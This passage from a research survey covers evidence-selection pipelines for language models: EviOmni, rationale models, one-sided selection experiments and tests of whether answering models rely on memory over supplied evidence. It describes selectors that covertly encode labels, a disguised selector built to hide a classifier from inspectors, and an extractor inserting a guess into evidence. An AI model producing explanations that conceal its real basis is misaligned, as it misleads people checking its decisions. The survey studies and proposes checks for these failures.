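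SEER's faithfulness score does not require exact quotation, so a paraphrase can score well. The system may also accept a less faithful extract if it does better on the other two scores. The conciseness score favours extracts that state the answer, which affects whether the selector or the answering step determines the final answer.

### EviOmni: reasoning before extracting

In EviOmni, a 2025 system by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, the extractor reasons about the passages before it writes anything for the answering step. In a small initial test, they used about 620 worked examples from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, to train one small model to reason and then extract, and another to extract directly. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several passages, the correct answer appeared in 67.7 per cent of the first model's extracts and 60.6 per cent of the second's.

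EviOmni itself learns by reinforcement learning from the correct answers, without evidence labels. For each training question, the model writes several responses, each with a reasoning part and an extract. It then answers the question three times per response, using

1. the passages and the reasoning,
2. the extract alone, or
3. the passages, the reasoning and the extract.

Each answer receives an F1 score for its overlap with the correct one. With F₁, F₂ and F₃ for these scores, the total reward is

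$$R = 0.8 \cdot \frac{F_1 + F_2 + F_3}{3} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}}$$

The length reward is higher for long reasoning and short extracts. An extract gets the full amount if it is at least 90 per cent shorter than the passages. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their question. Only F₂, which makes up about 27 per cent of the maximum reward, comes from an answer with the bottleneck in place. Training on F₂ alone gave an average accuracy of 39.1 per cent on three datasets, compared with 39.5 per cent with all three scores.

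In use, a separate model answers from the question and the extract. The table shows the percentage of questions for which it gave exactly the right answer when both models had 1.5 billion parameters. The step-by-step notes came from prompting a model to think step by step while answering the question.

| Dataset | No passages | All passages | Step-by-step notes | EviOmni extract | Extract shorter than passages by a factor of |
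|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 13.7 | 42.0 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 38 |
| TriviaQA | 29.1 | 57.0 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 39 |
| HotpotQA | 12.4 | 19.2 | 19.5 | 20.5 | 33 |
| 2WikiMultiHop | 18.7 | 32.4 | 37.2 | 38.8 | 42 |
| MuSiQue | 1.8 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 18.0 | 97 |

On the last three datasets, where each question needs several facts, the extracts did better than the full passages. So did the step-by-step notes, although they came from a prompt that asked for the answer itself. This suggests that much of the gain comes from reasoning done before the answering step. The extracts are also very short. On Natural Questions, five 100-word passages shrink to about 13 words in total, which leaves room for little more than a sentence containing the answer.

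EviOmni is one of the systems that pass on a summary. Its extractor is prompted to combine useful information into "a coherent narrative", and nothing requires the words to come from the passages. Zhao and colleagues give an example of a rewriting error by an extractor that does not reason first. The question was about the English composer of *The Midsummer Marriage*. The passage was about Michael Tippett, who wrote the opera, but it also mentioned his contemporary Benjamin Britten, and the extractor attributed the opera to Britten.

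EviOmni gave the right composer, but in another example it added a guess to its extract. The question was which award a book had been a finalist for, and the correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize. EviOmni correctly stated that the passages did not contain the answer, but then added that such articles are commonly nominated for awards "like the National Magazine Award". Zhao and colleagues present the example as a success because EviOmni reported that the evidence was missing. They attribute the wrong final answer, "National Magazine Award", to the search system working without EviOmni, so the example shows that a guess can enter the evidence but not that it misled an answering step.

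The answering prompt also includes an instruction to use the model's own knowledge if the documents do not help, so the answer may not be based on the extract even when the extract is perfect. A developer could remove that instruction and have the extractor reason as before but output sentence numbers, which code would use to copy the sentences from the documents. The answering step would then receive only real quotes, but it would have to combine the facts itself, so some of the improvement on multi-step questions might disappear.

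## When the selector has already decided the answer

If EviOmni's extractor output only sentence numbers, it could not add claims of its own, but it would still choose which sentences the answering step receives. A capable extractor can work out an answer as it reads and then choose sentences that lead to it. Premise 5 is that this does not happen, but nothing in the design prevents it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways the premise can fail.

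### Selections that carry the label unnoticed

In a Trojan explanation, the selection conveys the label in a form that readers don't notice. The selector might pick words near the start of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, or pick commas for one class and full stops for the other. It might also signal a class by leaving out any sign of the others.

To test whether trained systems allow this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to predict each system's decisions from the mask alone, the string of ones and zeros that marks which words the selector kept. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

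| Task | Guessing | Lei and colleagues' model | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDB) | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| Sentiment of single sentences | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
| Sentiment of electronics reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Topic of news articles | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

Jacovi and Goldberg say this shows that the predictors could have used the signal, not that they did. The classifiers could also have beaten guessing without any signal from the selection itself. The guessing column is calculated as if all labels were equally common, so a classifier could beat it by always naming a system's most frequent decision. A mask is also as long as its text, so it reveals the text's length, which may differ between good and bad reviews. These possibilities matter most for FRESH's 54.2 per cent, which is only slightly above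 chance.

In another test, with a better baseline, they predicted the decisions from the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and punctuation marks. On the film reviews, these predictions were correct 57.8 per cent of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 52.5 per cent for FRESH, compared with 51.2 per cent using the same measures from the full reviews. Joint training therefore seems to have concentrated such signals in the selection, while FRESH hardly did. An experimenter could test whether a predictor uses the mask by keeping the mask, replacing the selected words, and checking whether the decision stays the same.

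### The dominant selector

In the other failure, a dominant selector reaches a decision from one span of text and passes on a different span that will lead the predictor to the same decision, without any hidden signal. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the system has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and its selector has also learned to pick the kind of evidence people mark. People would avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so the selector passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs "negative". If the review had been about Hawaii, the system would have output "positive".

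"Disappointed" is a weaker clue in general, because people also write "not disappointed". But this selector passes the word on only when it has already decided on "negative", so among the predictor's inputs the word is as reliable as "Iran". The selection looks reasonable and the predictor follows it, but a reader who wanted to challenge the decision would be arguing about the wrong word.

Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" exposes the problem because it changes text outside the selection. The same kind of edit can be made in any pipeline. If the answer changes, unselected text affected the selector's choice, but someone still has to judge whether that text was a proper reason to choose differently. In the Curie example, even a good selector should respond to an edit that makes an unselected sentence relevant.

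### A classifier hidden in the selector

Zheng and colleagues show that a system can satisfy the bottleneck perfectly while the selector makes every decision.

1. Train an ordinary classifier to label reviews from the full text.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then passes on the first word of the review if the result is positive and the first two words if it is negative.
3. Train a second classifier to reproduce the first one's labels from these selections.

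The second classifier only has to count words. The system should be about as accurate as the best classifier available, because the hidden classifier uses the whole review, but the selected words don't explain its decision. A reader would soon notice the odd selections, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. Its selector passes on the three most positive words in the review if the hidden classifier's result is positive, and the three most negative if it is negative. A developer could then train a single network to imitate this selector, leaving no separate classifier for an inspector to find.

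The disguised version matters more for large models because it doesn't require the selector and the reader to share a code, as the word-counting version does. Any competent reader given three glowing words will output "positive".

Their synonym experiments, described earlier, support the narrower point that people cannot easily tell what a selector is doing. People checked 100 of the altered sentences and judged that 91 kept their sentiment, and that in all 91 the original selection was still adequate support. In the more accurate model, only 30 per cent of the changes in selection were at the replaced word, and many of the others were five or more words away. Guessing would match or beat the students' score of 45 out of 80 about one time in six. The study gives no sign that the students could predict the selector, though it was too small to rule out a slight ability to do so.

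### What carries over to large models

If a developer only prompts the selector and the answering model, the two have not been trained together, so they are unlikely to share a private code. The selector can still determine the answer without one. A large model can often answer the question from the document or from its weights while it selects evidence, and it can identify sentences that would convince another reader of that answer.

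Training an extractor on whether its extracts produce correct answers, as EviOmni does, restores the shared incentive of the older systems. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor can learn from meaningless fragments. A predictor trained on a random 10 per cent of each beer review reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training data. One trained on full reviews scored only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little information about the beer. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, which suggests it had largely memorised accidental patterns. In joint training, however, the selector learns from the predictor's successes, so it can start supplying whatever patterns the predictor has learned, and in one hand-picked example it selected only a full stop from a positive review.

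Liu and colleagues counter this with an attacker, a third network that searches each text for fragments that would make the predictor output the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative. This should help against meaningless signals, but it would not obviously stop a selector from passing on "disappointed", which does carry sentiment. For EviOmni, using a separate model to answer gives some protection against a private code, because that model was not part of the training, but no protection against well-chosen, one-sided sentences, which sway any reader.

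Sometimes the developer asks only for supporting evidence. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) includes a prompt for extracting the smallest parts of a text that "directly support the claim". If a pipeline passed the result to a separate call for a verdict, that call would receive only supporting evidence, however strongly the document contradicted the claim.

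### Experiments on one-sided selection

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) comes closest to testing premise 5. Xiao and Yu generated 200 small collections of documents about invented people and works. In each, three documents named the right author of a work and three named a wrong one. The model could search by keyword, see titles and short snippets, and open full documents, with eight actions in total. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user added that they believed the wrong author was the answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check.

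The table shows how often, in per cent, the search returned at least one document for the right author and how often the model opened one, without and with the wrong suggestion. The last column gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Returned | Opened | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.0 → 20.5 | 75.5 → 20.5 | −43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.5 → 34.5 | 75.5 → 33.0 | −42.0 |
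| Qwen3-Next | 75.5 → 66.0 | 58.0 → 25.5 | −34.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.5 → 75.0 | 74.5 → 67.5 | −21.5 |
| GLM-5 | 75.5 → 75.3 | 75.5 → 73.7 | −21.2 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 75.3 → 75.4 | 75.3 → 74.4 | −15.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 75.5 → 75.5 | 73.5 → 75.0 | +1.0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 79.5 → 80.5 | 76.5 → 78.0 | +2.0 |
| Opus 5 | 77.0 → 79.0 | 76.5 → 77.0 | +2.0 |

The small gains in the last three rows could be due to chance. One-sided selection can therefore be severe in some current models, but not all of them show it.

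Part of the effect in the two GPT models may come from the search tool. The share of Luna's queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14 to 79 per cent, and a keyword search for a name favours documents that mention it. A selector that receives the whole source text does not have this bias from search. Qwen3-Next is a better guide to how a selector might behave, because its searches usually returned a document for the right author. When they did, it opened one 77 per cent of the time without the suggestion and 39 per cent with it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax mostly failed after this step, often opening the opposing evidence and still giving a wrong answer.

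Xiao and Yu point out that the models may have been deferring to the user. When the model stated its own hypothesis before searching, the effects on accuracy were smaller and less consistent, ranging from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 9.5. But the names were invented, so the models were guessing rather than drawing on knowledge from training. The experiment is therefore little evidence of how a selector behaves when it already associates Warsaw with the Vistula.

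Other work suggests that a model's own answers do matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that models stuck to their first answer despite contrary evidence when they could see that answer. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Mistral-7B, a small model, gave fewer reasons for rejecting the alternatives on questions where it strongly favoured one answer from the start. This is a correlation, and those questions may have needed less argument.

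*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a game from psychology in which the player has to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing sets and learning whether each one fits. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of sets that could refute it. Instructions designed to counter this habit raised the average share of rules discovered from 42 to 56 per cent. This is only indirect evidence about selectors, because the models were generating tests, not choosing sentences from a text.

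One-sided reading can also begin without any prior belief. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave a publicly available research agent the same documents on 36 debate topics in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing documents first. They scored each document from −1 (fully against the claim) to 1 (fully for it). After two documents, the average score of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Xiao and colleagues note that a report based on such reading can cite every document correctly and still mislead.

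*DeepTRACE* (2025) found that the research modes of commercial AI products gave one-sided answers to between 54.7 and 94.8 per cent of debate questions, depending on the product. These figures describe the finished answers, so the one-sidedness could have come from how the products selected evidence, how they wrote the answers, or both.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies what a selector learns in training while passing only its selection to a separate answering step. An experiment that did both would test premise 5 directly.

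The source text could contain, in random order, two statements that Ilsa Torvane was born in Quendry, two equally credible statements that she was born in Brask, and statements naming each town's river. The experimenter would fine-tune one copy of the selector on articles that say she was born in Quendry, and another on the same articles with Quendry changed to Brask. A third copy would get no extra training. Each copy could select up to six sentences, enough to include both sides. A model that had never encountered Torvane would perform the answering step.

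The question, source text and answering step would be the same throughout. If the pipeline answered "the Tessarin" more often with the Quendry-trained selector than with the Brask-trained one, the difference would have to come from what the selectors had learned. No user would have suggested an answer, so deference could not explain it, and the answering step would have no memory of its own. With 400 such texts about different invented people, the share of answers that matched the planted belief would be accurate to within about five percentage points. Adding more evidence for one birthplace would show how much evidence it takes to overcome the belief.

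A positive result would show that something other than the text determined which side the reader saw, which is enough to reject the premise. It would not show whether the selector had computed an answer before choosing.

### Answering first and selecting afterwards

Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that select-then-predict pipelines often make a prediction before selecting evidence, so the actual order is predict, select, predict. They propose making that first prediction explicit, in an order they call predict-select-verify.

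1. The predictor answers from the full text.
2. The selector picks text that supports this answer.
3. The predictor receives the selection alone and must give the same answer again.

The selector cannot influence the decision, because the decision is made first. This order also avoids the loss of accuracy that comes from predicting on partial text. But Jacovi and Goldberg give up the claim that the decision was based on the selected text, and require only that the text be enough to produce the same answer.

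Even that guarantee can be meaningless with a large model, because a model that answers from memory would pass the check with the wrong evidence. The check is informative only if the model gives a different answer, or none, without the evidence. A developer could test this by asking the question without the evidence, or by replacing the names with invented ones before the third step.

Many selections can pass the check, including trivial ones such as the word "nice" in a long, mixed review. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want an explanation to show why the model gave one answer and not a particular alternative. The user picks the alternative and marks a passage h that seems to support it. If the predictor outputs the alternative when given only h, a search finds the shortest addition that restores the original answer c:

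$$h_c = \arg\min_{h + h_\Delta} |h + h_\Delta| \quad \text{such that} \quad |h_\Delta| > 0 \ \text{ and } \ m_p\big((h + h_\Delta) \odot x\big) = c$$

Here m_p is the predictor, x is the full text, ⊙ keeps only the marked words, and h_Δ is the added part. In one of their examples, a model classified a business article about faulty Siemens phones as science and technology. It classified the body correctly without the headline, but adding any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline brought back the wrong class, so a developer can see where the error came from.

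Zheng and colleagues object that the predictor's output may be arbitrary when most of a text's words are missing, because the predictor doesn't normally receive such texts. Jacovi and Goldberg had partly addressed this by including randomly masked texts in the predictor's training. The objection is also weaker for a large model that receives a few complete sentences, because these form an ordinary short text.

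The deeper disagreement is about the purpose of selection. Zheng and colleagues still want a selector that people understand to choose the evidence before any decision is made. Otherwise, they argue, accepting its selection is no different from accepting the output of a single opaque model. Current large models can't meet this condition, because nobody can directly determine why such a model chose a sentence. Predict-select-verify offers a weaker guarantee, but a developer can check that it holds.

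### Evidence for every candidate answer

A developer who wants to keep the selection step first can ask for evidence on each possible answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's contrastive search can run once for each alternative. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) divides the work between calls. One prompt collects only the evidence that supports a claim, because a separate process gathers the evidence against it. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) applies a similar idea to web research with HypoSearch, which compares evidence on several hypotheses before committing its searches to one of them.

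In tests they describe as exploratory, Xiao and Yu tried two simple instructions on six of their models after the user had made a wrong suggestion. The first told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and it raised accuracy by 40.0 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.0 for Luna and 23.0 for Qwen3-Next. The second told the model to open at least one source for each candidate it had seen, and it raised accuracy for the same three models by 21.0, 16.5 and 1.5 points. MiniMax opened more opposing evidence under the first instruction but became 10.5 points less accurate, so a balanced selection of evidence does not help if the model handles it badly.

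In a two-call pipeline, the selector would run once per candidate answer, and the answering step would receive all the results in random order. This is simple for multiple-choice questions, but for open questions another step must first list the candidates, and any answer missing from that list gets no evidence. The selector could also return the best sentence for the answer it favours and a weak one for its rival, which would look balanced to a reader who had not seen the source text.

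A developer can catch this by comparing the selection with the documents it came from. Xiao and colleagues predict which way every available document points, then correct the prediction using the documents the agent read and the recorded probability that it would choose each one. For the public research agent, the average error in estimating the overall direction of the evidence fell from 0.57, when they used only what the agent had read, to 0.23 with this method. Without the correction, the error was 0.24, so nearly all the improvement came from taking the unread documents into account.

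## When the answering model relies on memory instead of the evidence

Even a fair and complete selection explains the answer only if the answering step uses it, as premise 4 assumes. In parametric bypass, the model answers from its weights instead, so the selection has no effect on the answer even though it looks like the basis for it.

### Changing the evidence and holding the question fixed

To test for bypass, the experimenter applies the run-time edit described earlier to the selection rather than the source text. After the selector finishes, the experimenter edits the selection to support a different answer and repeats the answering call with the same question, instructions and model. Editing the source text could also change which sentences the selector chooses, so the experimenter would not know which call had caused the answer to change.

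In the Curie example, an answering step that still replies "the Vistula" after "Vistula" becomes "Danube" in its selection has bypassed that sentence.

The original run could not have settled this. Suppose the model answers from memory in a share m of runs and from the selection in the rest, and makes no mistakes either way. Then

$$P(\text{Vistula} \mid \text{original}) = m + (1-m) = 1, \qquad P(\text{Vistula} \mid \text{altered}) = m$$

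A model that never uses its evidence and one that always does would both score 100 per cent on the original sentences. Only the altered sentence shows how often a model relies on memory (m). Real models don't behave this simply, partly because a conflict between memory and evidence may itself change which one the model uses.

### Four probes

Researchers use four main probes for reliance on memory, and each has a different blind spot.

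| Probe | In the Curie example | Sign of memory | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | No sentences | "The Vistula" | A model may know the answer and still use the evidence when it has some. |
| Unrelated evidence | Two sentences about beer | "The Vistula" | Irrelevant text can suppress an answer the model would otherwise recall. |
| Substituted entity | "Vistula" becomes "Danube" | "The Vistula" | The model may copy the new name without using the rest of the sentence. |
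| Invented entities | The Torvane sentences and question | None is possible | A model that needs the evidence here may ignore it when it knows the answer. |

The question-only baseline is the easiest to run, and benchmark designers often use it as a filter. *RECON* (2026), which tests reasoning over long case files, gave three models 1,604 questions without the files and told them to abstain when unsure. It then dropped the 190 questions (11.8 per cent) that at least two of the models answered correctly. Questions that only one model answered correctly stayed in, so that model could still answer them from memory.

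A low score without the text can also mislead. *SpecRead* (2026) asks about hardware specifications. On one type of question, accuracy was 60 per cent with the text and zero without it, which suggests that memory was no help. Another type asks the model to find a contradiction planted in the text. This is impossible without the text, so the paper rightly draws no conclusion from the model's score of zero without it.

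Unrelated evidence keeps the prompt closer to normal use. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Krishna, Roy and Iyyer that a system for writing long answers did about as well with random documents as with the ones it had retrieved, which is strong evidence that it was not using them. A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because an irrelevant passage can itself lead a model to abandon its trained answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes a 2024 experiment in which six models did so in over 60 per cent of cases when such a passage preceded the question. The random-context test of the 2022 selection-inference system may therefore have understated how much that system could recall.

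Supposedly unrelated text may also contain clues to the answer. *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025) checks for this by running models with only the distracting documents and again with no documents. If accuracy is higher with the distractors, they probably contain clues.

Substitution directly tests whether the model relies on the evidence, but a changed answer may only mean that the model copied a name. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues altered passages so that they no longer supported an answer. The models were largely unaffected by the change in meaning and still output a likely name from the passages. For example, a model that answers "the Danube" might still do so when given "Warsaw does not lie on the Danube".

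Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested this kind of negation on Pythia, a family of open models. Adding "not" to a false statement about a country's capital made little difference to the smallest model (160 million parameters), but it cut the 12-billion-parameter model's preference for the false capital by 42 percentage points. Larger models are therefore less prone to blind copying, at least in this family.

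Invented names are most useful alongside substitution. If an answering step correctly answers "the Tessarin" to the Torvane question but wrongly answers "the Vistula" to the Danube version, it can combine two sentences but doesn't when it already has an answer from memory. If it gets both wrong, the problem may be poor reading.

### The substitution experiment of 2021

Longpre and colleagues built a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, place, organisation, date or number, then replaces that answer throughout the passage with another, usually of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

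They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. With p_o for the share of altered passages after which the model kept the original answer, and p_s for the share after which it gave the substitute, their memorization ratio is

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If a model gives the old answer 20 per cent of the time, the new one 50 per cent and another answer the remaining 30 per cent, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29 per cent. It leaves out the third group, which was often large. Some of those answers were made up, and others came from the wrong part of the passage.

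The models were versions of T5, a Google language model, fine-tuned on Natural Questions. On questions from the training set or similar ones, the ratio rose from under 15 per cent in the smallest model (60 million parameters) to at least 50 per cent in the largest (11 billion). Models trained on passages that often lacked the answer learned to ignore passages. Training on passages that always contained the answer almost eliminated this. A developer who fine-tunes an answering model on the output of a poor selector could therefore teach it to ignore the evidence.

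To check their test, Longpre and colleagues also looked for the intended answers in the altered passages. They found them 82 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent in the original passages. A few apparent failures to follow the evidence may therefore be due to faults in the altered text.

### Whether an instruction is enough

The obvious remedy is to tell the model to use only the evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, published in May 2026, tested this on five models with facts about films, books and people. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film, followed by the question. The table shows the percentage of times the models gave the false answer. Where there are two figures, the first is for the least popular third of subjects and the second is for the most popular third, measured by Wikipedia page views.

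| Model | Sentence and question only | After first giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 → 98.7 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 → 98.7 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 → 97.3 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 → 94.0 | 64.4 → 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 → 72.0 | 84.6 → 53.8 | 50.6 |

In a further condition, the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, and all five followed it essentially every time. This is encouraging for pipelines, whose second prompt usually contains such an instruction. The middle column is a warning for designs in which the answering step also receives a draft answer, because models held on to an answer they had already given, especially on well-known subjects. (DeepSeek's figures exaggerate this, since a quarter of its replies in that condition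 matched neither answer.)

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) tested six models on a task that required answering from a passage alone, and all six did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. To identify those beliefs, the researchers asked each model the same questions in several wordings and kept only consistent answers. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, tiny aliens made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, during a dance party. The models had to ignore their own beliefs and choose among four options. The gap was widest for GPT-5.2, added in a later revision of the paper, which scored about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones.

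Some of the 31-point gap may come from ordinary reading errors, so it does not measure how often the model bypasses the passage. A model that misreads a passage can still answer correctly from memory if the passage agrees with what it remembers, so the error goes unnoticed. Memory cannot correct a misreading when the passage contradicts it.

The tasks probably explain much of the difference between the two papers. In *Three Regimes*, the answer is a name in the document's only sentence, so the model just has to copy it. Sun and colleagues found that contradictions made little difference when the model extracted a sentence from the passage, but had larger effects when it had to paraphrase or infer. An answering step that must combine "born in Warsaw" with "Warsaw lies on the Danube" is closer to these harder tasks, so the near-perfect compliance with single sentences may not carry over.

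### Plausibility, familiarity and wording

Sun and colleagues found that when models were supposed to ignore the passage, plausible evidence clearly swayed them more than absurd evidence. Asked to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was right 89.2 per cent of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 33.7 per cent when the passage plausibly contradicted it and 71.8 per cent when the contradiction was absurd. When the models were supposed to rely on the passage, they showed no strong preference for plausible claims.

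Whether a model follows a passage depends on how the passage presents a claim as well as how likely the claim is. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated on it made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. Repetition had a similar effect. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model preferred it in 85 to 97 per cent of cases. A selector that keeps one bare sentence and discards the supporting text around it may therefore make the answering model more likely to rely on memory, although nobody in these studies tested a selector.

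Models usually rely more on memory when the subject is familiar, as the table above shows for most of the five models. But in Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, only 17 of the 31 models clearly relied more on memory for countries that people mention often, and the largest, Qwen3-32B, showed no such trend. Less intuitively, Augenstein reports that facts that change often were harder to override with new context than facts that never change. This is unfortunate for pipelines, because changing facts are a major reason to supply documents.

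Familiarity can have this effect only if the model has learned the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore also measured recall without any false statement in the prompt. On a set of questions about who wrote various books, Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters gave no correct answers. When the prompt contained a false author, these models failed to give remembered answers because they had not learned them, rather than because they were following the evidence.

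The wording of the question had the largest effect. With the question-and-answer prompt about capitals, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered answer. When the same false statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of Poland is", the model preferred the remembered capital 95 per cent of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues used raw text without the usual chat formatting, so a deployed assistant might be less sensitive to wording. But a bypass rate measured with one prompt may not hold for another, so developers need to test the exact prompt their pipeline uses.

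Memory can also distort the scoring, because many researchers use a language model to judge whether an answer matches the expected one. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with human judgments and found cases in which GPT-4o marked an answer wrong for contradicting the facts, although it was correct according to the passage. Such a judge would underestimate how often an answering step follows altered evidence. Matching the answer against the two known names avoids this problem.

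### What happens inside the model

Jin and colleagues (2024) reported that some attention heads, called memory heads, mainly bring facts from the weights into the answer, while others, called context heads, mainly bring in words from the prompt. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, later work found that the same head can switch roles after a slight change in the conflict between memory and prompt, so disabling a few heads is not a dependable way to control the model. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) studied entropy neurons, which affect how confident the model's output is without greatly changing the ranking of possible words. Switching off 12 of these neurons in Phi-1.5, a small model, made it copy from the prompt slightly more often. Only 0.4 per cent of answers from memory became answers from the prompt, compared with 0.2 per cent after switching off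 random neurons. Among answers that came from neither source, 2.5 per cent became copies, compared with 0.3 per cent for random neurons. Entropy neurons seem to reduce copying, but they account for very little of the choice between memory and evidence.

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, had more success with a single direction in the model's internal activations. They averaged the activations for questions alone and for the same questions after a contradicting passage, then took the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model ran moved answers towards memory, and subtracting it moved them towards the passage. This method can control which source the model follows, but it does not show that the model normally chooses between them in this way.

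### Overt and silent bypass

Bypass is overt when the answer contradicts the selection, as when the model replies "the Vistula" after receiving "Warsaw lies on the Danube". It is silent when the output shows no sign of it. This can happen when memory and evidence agree and the model recalls "the Vistula" without using the sentence that names the river. It can also happen when the selection is incomplete. If the selector passes on only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model can still answer correctly by supplying the river from memory.

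Overt bypass makes the pipeline unreliable, but a reader can see that something is wrong by comparing the answer with the selection. Silent bypass does more harm to someone who uses the selection as an explanation, because that reader believes changing the selected sentence would change the answer. They may spend time checking or correcting it without affecting the output. Suppose a hospital changes a patient's dose from the usual one to an unusual one. A pipeline that had always given the right dose from memory would still give the usual dose, and its earlier correct answers would have given no warning.

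A reader could notice that the selected sentence, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", does not mention a river. But many readers also know which river runs through Warsaw and may fill the gap without noticing. The correct answer then hides the selector's mistake as well as the model's use of memory. When the evidence supports the answer the model remembers, even a careful reader cannot detect that the model relied on memory.

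Automatic checks have the same limitation. A model can give good answers, score well for support, and still often depart from evidence that conflicts with its memory. *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary questions with retrieved passages. GPT-4o included more of the correct answers, and a program that checks whether passages support an answer gave the two models similar scores, 75.1 and 76.9. On a separate set of questions with altered passages, GPT-4o gave the answer in the passage only 36.0 per cent of the time, compared with 55.1 per cent for Llama.

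Substitution can expose silent bypass, because a model that was only reciting "the Vistula" will usually still do so when the sentence changes. If the answer does change, that is weaker evidence that the model normally uses the passage, because the contradiction itself may have led it to use a passage it would otherwise have ignored. Augenstein reports that models checking claims often preferred the context when it conflicted with their memory, but relied more on memory in common-sense questions, where conflicts were fewer. The tasks also differed, so this is only suggestive. If conflict does have this effect, a model could pass every substitution test and still answer from memory whenever the evidence agrees with that memory.

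### Training and decoding remedies

Longpre and colleagues reduced the model's reliance on memory by adding passages with substituted answers to the training data and labelling those answers as correct. The additions were about a quarter the size of the original training set. On questions from the training set, the memorization ratio fell from 29.5 to 2.6 per cent. Accuracy on the unaltered versions of those questions fell by 6 points, but it rose by 7 points on questions whose answers were new to the model and by 4 on questions about news articles.

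Contrastive decoding leaves the weights alone. At each word, the software computes the model's probabilities with and without the evidence and favours words that the evidence made more likely. One common form gives each candidate word w the score

$$(1+\alpha)\log p(w \mid z, q) - \alpha \log p(w \mid q)$$

where z is the selection, q the question and α the strength of the correction. Suppose that, with the altered sentence in the prompt, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Vistula" and 0.4 to "Danube", and that without it the figures are 0.95 and 0.01. An ordinary decoder would choose "Vistula". With α = 1, the relative weights become 0.6²/0.95 ≈ 0.38 for "Vistula" and 0.4²/0.01 = 16 for "Danube", so "Danube" wins easily. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that its version of the method improved results on questions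 altered in Longpre and colleagues' way.

Li and colleagues compared this approach with their own training method, GenDiE. GenDiE first has the model write sentences without the passages, then trains it to prefer correct sentences over these. In later rounds, the model writes several candidate sentences with the passages available, scores each one by its probability given those passages, and learns from the better ones. The training used no altered passages. The table shows how often versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave the answer stated in an altered passage.

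| Method | Answer follows the passage (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with contrastive decoding | 49.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with beam search | 59.7 |
| GenDiE | 73.7 |
| GenDiE with a search over whole sentences | 84.6 |

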